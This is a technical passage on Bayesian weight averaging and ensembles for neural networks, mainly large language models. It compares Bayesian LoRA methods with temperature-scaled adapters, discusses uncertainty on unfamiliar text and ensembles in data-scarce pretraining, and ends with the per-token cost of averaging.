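HMC is the clearest example of a method that detects unfamiliar inputs better than a deep ensemble but predicts corrupted ones worse. With a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC for detecting images of house numbers was 0.881, against 0.853 for the ensemble, but the ensemble predicted corrupted images much better. The unconstrained weights may contribute to both results, since they make the sampled networks disagree when an input has unfamiliar features, whether or not those features matter for the label. A specialised detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, a measure of distance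 that accounts for correlations, outperformed both on house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.991. On images from CIFAR-100, which look much more like the training data, HMC scored 0.857, the ensemble 0.853 and the specialised detector 0.882.

In the sleep study by Sørensen and colleagues, averaging often made unfamiliar recordings and faulty signals easier to detect. It also helped select which cases to pass to an expert. But it did not help identify the recordings on which two human scorers disagreed. Such disagreement can reflect ambiguity in the signal, which remains even if the network's weights are known exactly.

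## Does averaging help large language models?

A large language model is a network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text, then often fine-tune it on a smaller data set for a particular task. The data determine the weights much better in pretraining than in fine-tuning, so averaging over weights helps less in pretraining.

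### How much the data leave open

In pretraining on abundant text, the network sees each passage about once. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite a common recipe of 20 training tokens per weight, and note that developers who want small, cheap models now use as many as 2,000. In linear regression, 20 observations per coefficient give an average h of 0.05, and averaging improves log predictive density by about 0.0006 nats per prediction. With 2,000, the improvement is less than a ten-millionth of a nat. These figures are only a rough guide, because a language model isn't a linear regression and neighbouring tokens aren't independent. But a network that sees each passage about once also has little chance to memorise it, which fits Berta and colleagues' remark that networks trained in a single pass are often well calibrated.

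Fine-tuning is closer to the conditions in which averaging should help. A typical data set has a few hundred to a few thousand examples, and the network trains on each of them many times. It soon fits nearly all of them with high confidence, and it is just as confident on new examples that it gets wrong.

### Posteriors over adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product BA of two thin matrices. Fine-tuning changes only A and B. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, this means training 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million.

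Even one such adapter has about 100 weights for each example in a training set of 640. Bayesian versions of LoRA therefore put a posterior on A and B and average the predictions over it, while treating the pretrained weights as known. The main versions differ in how they obtain the posterior:

- Laplace-LoRA (Yang and colleagues, 2024) fits a KFAC Laplace approximation around a finished adapter and predicts with the linearised network.
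- BLoB (Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies mean-field variational inference to A and leaves B as a single estimate. Since BA is linear in A, the Gaussian on A gives a Gaussian on the full weight matrix, which avoids the bending that spoiled sampled predictions in the w₁w₂x example.
- IVON-LoRA replaces the usual optimiser, AdamW, with IVON, which learns a mean and a variance for every entry of both matrices.
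- Training-free Bayesianization (TFB; Shi and colleagues, 2025) adds Gaussian noise to a finished adapter, with less noise in the directions that B amplifies most. It searches for the largest noise level that keeps the loss on a chosen data set almost unchanged.

TFB sets its noise level from a user-chosen tolerance rather than from Bayes' rule, so its averaged prediction is only loosely a posterior predictive.

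### Comparison with a recalibrated adapter

In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) compared these methods, except IVON-LoRA, on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The comparison included output temperature scaling, an ensemble of ten adapters, and ScalaBL, a variational method with a posterior over only r numbers per adapted matrix, where r is the rank. Most of the Bayesian averages used ten samples. One task was Winogrande, in which the model chooses which of two names fills a blank in a sentence. The table gives results for the 8-billion-weight model, averaged over four random seeds.

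| Method | Accuracy, 640 examples | ECE, 640 examples | Log loss, 160 examples | Log loss, 640 | Log loss, 2,558 | Log loss, 10,234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adapter | 76.0% | 22.7% | 3.03 | 2.61 | 1.42 | 0.362 |
| Plain adapter, recalibrated | 76.0% | 12.6% | 0.636 | 0.583 | 0.516 | 0.369 |
| Ensemble of ten | 76.0% | 19.8% | 2.54 | 1.80 | 0.738 | 0.358 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 76.0% | 18.9% | 0.652 | 0.605 | 0.466 | 0.338 |
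| BLoB | 77.1% | 10.8% | 0.722 | 0.613 | 0.439 | 0.356 |
| ScalaBL | 76.1% | 12.5% | 0.803 | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.390 |
| TFB | 76.1% | 19.9% | 2.06 | 1.87 | 0.993 | 0.361 |

Always predicting 50:50 would give a log loss of 0.69 nats. With 640 training examples, the plain adapter is right 76% of the time but has a log loss of 2.61, so its loss on each wrong answer must average about 11 nats. Fitting a single temperature removes most of this loss, and none of the averaging methods beats the recalibrated adapter until there are 2,558 training examples. BLoB and ScalaBL then beat it by nearly 0.08 nats. With 10,234 examples, all the methods are within about 0.05 nats of one another.

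The recalibrated adapter had an unusual advantage because the researchers fitted its temperature on 30,164 extra labelled examples, which anyone who had them would use for training. But a temperature fitted on that many examples should have brought ECE well below 12.6%, and with the largest training set, recalibration made the log loss slightly worse. The validation questions may have been easier than the test questions. If so, recalibration would look better with a validation set that matched the test set more closely.

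ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, allows a fairer comparison, with 1,119 training examples and only 299 for fitting the temperature. The table gives the log loss for each model size.

| Weights in the model | Plain adapter | Recalibrated | Ensemble of ten | BLoB | ScalaBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 3.96 | 1.06 | 2.53 | 0.902 | 1.015 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.97 | 0.658 | 1.42 | 0.634 | 0.603 |
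| 4 billion | 1.00 | 0.373 | 0.738 | 0.351 | 0.416 |
| 8 billion | 0.833 | 0.277 | 0.640 | 0.258 | 0.264 |
| 14 billion | 0.544 | 0.219 | 0.328 | 0.261 | 0.269 |

BLoB's lead over the recalibrated adapter falls from 0.16 nats for the smallest model to about 0.02 for the middle three, and the recalibrated adapter leads by 0.04 for the largest. Samplawski and colleagues point out that fine-tuning hardly changes the larger models' accuracy on such questions, because these models already answer most of them correctly. For these models, Bayesian adaptation then does little more than recalibrate, and it takes more computation than recalibrating directly.

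Averages did better on MathVerse, a set of math problems with diagrams, where the 8-billion-parameter vision model had 1,465 training examples and often answered incorrectly. ScalaBL raised accuracy from 51% to 58%, which recalibration can't do, and its log loss was 1.07, compared with 1.14 for the recalibrated adapter.

A low calibration error was sometimes a sign of failure. With the smallest model and 640 Winogrande examples, BLoB had the lowest ECE of all the methods, at 1.6%, but its accuracy was 50.1% and its log loss was that of a coin flip. It had learned nothing, and its predicted probabilities were close to 50%. On ARC-Challenge with the 8-billion-weight model, Laplace-LoRA was 88% accurate but had an ECE of 43%. A model that accurate can be overconfident by at most 12 points, so Laplace-LoRA must have been underconfident because its posterior was far too wide.

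On a task of matching plotted curves to formulas, with 10,000 training examples, the ensemble had a log loss of 0.132 and a single adapter had 0.092. By Jensen's inequality, the ensemble's members must have been worse on average than the separately trained adapter, so the study may understate what an ensemble of well-trained adapters can do.

Gains over an adapter that hasn't been recalibrated are therefore weak evidence for averaging. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method lowers log loss by up to 76% on models of 7 to 30 billion weights, using about 1.2 times the training compute of LoRA. In the Winogrande table, fitting one temperature with 640 examples lowers log loss by 78%.

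### Averaging or better training?

BLoB and IVON-LoRA train at randomly perturbed weights, which could give a better single adapter even without averaging. Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025) separated this effect from that of averaging in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* by testing each posterior both at its mean and with ten samples. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on six data sets of commonsense, science and reading questions. The table gives averages over the six.

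| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, plug-in | 79.5% | 18.7% | 1.74 |
| Laplace-LoRA (KFAC), average | 79.2% | 8.2% | 0.55 |
| BLoB, mean only | 80.1% | 10.9% | 0.65 |
| BLoB, ten samples | 78.4% | 5.4% | 0.52 |
| IVON-LoRA, mean only | 80.8% | 13.3% | 0.80 |
| IVON-LoRA, ten samples | 80.7% | 10.1% | 0.65 |

BLoB improves on AdamW by 1.22 nats when it averages over adapters and by 1.09 nats when it predicts with a single one. For IVON-LoRA, the improvements are 1.09 and 0.94 nats. So nearly nine tenths of the apparent benefit of these Bayesian methods comes from finding a better single adapter, which needs only one forward pass. For IVON-LoRA, the researchers also set to zero the 10% of adapter weights with the largest posterior variance. An earlier study, *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2024), also found better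 accuracy and calibration than AdamW on Llama-2 7B.

Sampling then raises log predictive density by 0.13 nats for BLoB and 0.15 for IVON-LoRA, but lowers BLoB's accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The mean adapters are still overconfident, with an ECE above 10%, so recalibrating them would probably produce part of the same gain.

Laplace-LoRA is the exception. Its posterior is centred on the AdamW adapter, so its whole gain of 1.19 nats comes from averaging. But accuracy hardly changes, so averaging mainly makes a very overconfident network less confident. Temperature scaling does the same, and worked slightly better on the smaller Winogrande sets.

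### Unfamiliar text

Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, fine-tuned the last attention layer of Llama 3 (218 million of the model's 8 billion weights) on school science textbooks. They trained one version with ordinary SGD. For the other, they sampled the layer's weights by running ten chains of stochastic gradient HMC in parallel and kept the last network from each.

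For the test, they removed the last word from 100 scientific statements and had the models predict the next token. They then repeated this with the statements translated into Samoan, a language absent from the textbooks, and measured how well each model's uncertainty separated the two languages. For the ten networks they used two measures. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. Epistemic uncertainty subtracts the mean entropy of the individual predictions:

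H(p̄) − (1/S) Σₛ H(pₛ)

The difference is large only when the networks disagree, and it is always zero for a single network.

| Model | AUROC, total uncertainty | AUROC, epistemic uncertainty | Loss on English statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 without fine-tuning | 0.62 | – | 4.68 |
| SGD | 0.80 | – | 4.20 |
| Ten sampled networks | 0.90 | 0.95 | 4.4 |

*Position* lists this result as a rise in AUROC from 0.80 to 0.95 and in loss from 4.20 to 4.40. Sampling raises the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.90 when detection is measured the same way for both models, and using disagreement as the signal adds the remaining 0.05.

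The loss is the negative log probability of one token per statement, which is a proper log score, but it covers only 100 predictions. If the difference between the two models has a standard deviation of 1 nat across statements, the 95% interval for the mean difference is ±0.2 nats, as large as the observed difference. If the difference is real, Jensen's inequality implies that the sampled networks are on average at least 0.2 nats worse than the SGD network, and that averaging ten of them was not enough to make up for this.

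Duffield and colleagues found no such improvement in epistemic uncertainty when they took the samples from one long chain, which they suspect stayed in a single basin. An ensemble of ten ordinary SGD runs might therefore have detected the Samoan text about as well. Telling Samoan from English is also much easier than noticing an unfamiliar topic in English.

On milder shifts, temperature scaling did about as well as averaging. Samplawski and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen3 model on elementary science questions and tested it on school and university subjects. On biology, the log loss was 1.78 for the plain adapter, 1.15 for the adapter with temperature scaling and 1.14 for BLoB. On physics, it was 1.41 with temperature scaling and 1.38 for BLoB, about the same as guessing uniformly among four answers.

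Disagreement between sampled adapters can also guide which examples to label. One test started with ten labelled examples and added ten at a time. The Bayesian methods chose examples using the epistemic measure above, and the single adapters used the entropy of their predictions. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA reached a lower log loss than the single adapters, and ScalaBL did especially well. The result doesn't show whether the Bayesian methods chose better examples or predicted better from so few.

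### Pretraining when text is scarce

The supply of web text grows far more slowly than the computing power available for training. Kim and colleagues therefore asked how best to pretrain on a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing power. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion weights on several passes over 200 million tokens of web text. Each model had about as many weights as there were tokens, or more.

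With the usual settings, training for more passes over the data or using larger models eventually led to overfitting. Raising weight decay to as much as about 30 times the standard value prevented this, and the loss then fell steadily as the models grew. The researchers compared larger models with ensembles of separately trained models by fitting a curve to each series and reading off the loss it approaches.

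| Recipe | Loss per token (nats) |
|---|---|
| Single model, standard weight decay | 3.75 (best found) |
| Single model, tuned weight decay, unlimited size | 3.43 |
| Ensemble of 300-million-weight models, unlimited members | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings chosen for the ensemble | 3.27 |
| Unlimited members of unlimited size | 3.17 |

An ensemble of three 300-million-weight models beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The limits are extrapolations from four or five points, but repeating the single-model series with other random seeds moved its limit by at most 0.02 nats, much less than the gap between the recipes. Ensembles of 150-million-weight models never matched the single-model limit, so the members have to be large enough.

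Ensembles usually did best with twice the passes over the text and half the weight decay that suited a single model. These settings make each member overfit more but improve the average. In an early experiment, training ten members jointly on the loss of their combined prediction beat a single model by only 0.02 nats.

These deep ensembles average logits, so they don't test the posterior predictive. But they show that when text is scarce, an ensemble gets a much better log score than a single solution, even if the single model is carefully regularised and its size is unlimited. In the image experiments, ensembles had no such clear advantage over larger networks.

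A single network can retain much of the gain from an ensemble. An ensemble of eight models had a loss of 3.32, against 3.57 for the best single model of the same size as its members. A new 300-million-weight student model, trained on a mixture of the original text and text generated by the ensemble, reached 3.36, which keeps 83% of the gain. More surprisingly, a student trained in the same way on text from one 300-million-weight model outperformed its teacher and roughly matched the 3.43 limit.

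The effect of more text on the gain is less clear. The experiments went up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the fitted curves have nearly the same shape for every recipe. The loss above its floor falls roughly as the number of tokens to the power −0.235. If the floors are equal, each doubling of the data shrinks the gap between ensembles and single models by only 15%, whereas under the regular theory it would shrink by three quarters. At the 15% rate, the 0.26-nat gap between the limits of 3.43 and 3.17 would still be about 0.05 nats at 200 billion tokens. That is a long extrapolation, and it applies to models that pass over their data repeatedly, not to a single pass over fresh text.

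Kim and colleagues also continued the pretraining of Llama 3.2 3B on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Mean accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 35.8% for one model and 40.6% for an ensemble of eight. Averaging the weights of the separately trained models did slightly better than the ensemble and needed only one forward pass. For models pretrained from scratch, weight averaging gave nearly random answers. It probably worked for the Llama models because runs that start from the same pretrained network stay in one basin of the loss.

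### Averaging tokens or whole sequences

In most of the fine-tuning experiments, the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a choice. A longer text raises the earlier question of predicting several labels together, because each token is a label. The probability of a text under one model is the product of its token probabilities. The whole-text average is the mean of these products over the adapters, which is the joint posterior predictive. The token average is the product of the mean probabilities at each token, with each mean taken over the adapters.

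Suppose two adapters are equally plausible, and wherever British and American spellings differ, one gives the British form a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. For a text with ten such words, all British, the whole-text average gives the spellings a probability of 0.17. The token average gives them 0.001, which is 5.2 nats worse, because it weights the adapters equally at every word. The whole-text average in effect reweights the adapters after each word. After one British spelling, the first adapter has 90% of the weight and the next British spelling gets a probability of 0.82.

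This advantage depends on one adapter being right throughout the text. If five of the ten spellings are British and five American, both adapters fit the text badly and the token average is better by 5.1 nats. Sharing one draw caused the same problem in the N(θ, 1) example, where the outcomes varied.

Averaging the probabilities that an ensemble's members assign to a whole text can never give that text more probability than the best member does. The pretraining ensembles gained 0.25 nats per token over a single model, although the overall losses of models trained from different seeds had a standard deviation of only 0.008 nats. Averaging over whole texts could produce a gain that large only if the members' losses on individual texts differed far more than their overall losses do. The gain therefore comes mostly from combining the models' predictions at each token.

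### The cost per token

Averaging over ten adapters takes ten forward passes for every token the model reads or writes. Samplawski and colleagues ran the passes one after another, so averaging needed no more memory than a plain adapter but was much slower. Laplace-LoRA avoids the repeated passes, but it was slower than the plain adapter and needed far more memory on large models. For free text, it also has to store a derivative for every pair of adapter weight and vocabulary token, which comes to 100 billion numbers for a million adapter weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

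An ordinary adapter adds no computation at prediction time, because BA can be added to W₀ once beforehand. Averaging predictions over several adapters rules out this merging. Sampling only the last layers takes less computation. Duffield and colleagues sampled ten versions of the last attention layer, which need little extra computation but still add about 2 billion weights to store.

If the average is over whole texts, generating a text takes less compute than scoring one, because a sample from that average can be generated by picking one adapter at random and using it for the whole text. This takes one pass per token, whereas sampling from the token average takes a pass through each of the ten adapters per token.

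Cong and colleagues used whole outputs in this way to solve school mathematics problems with Qwen-2.5-3B. They generated 32 solutions per problem and took a majority vote on the final number. Accuracy was 66.9% with AdamW, 68.3% with the mean of the IVON-LoRA posterior and 68.7% when the solutions came from different sampled adapters. Varying the adapter adds no forward passes, because voting already requires many solutions. Most of the improvement over AdamW again came from the better single adapter.
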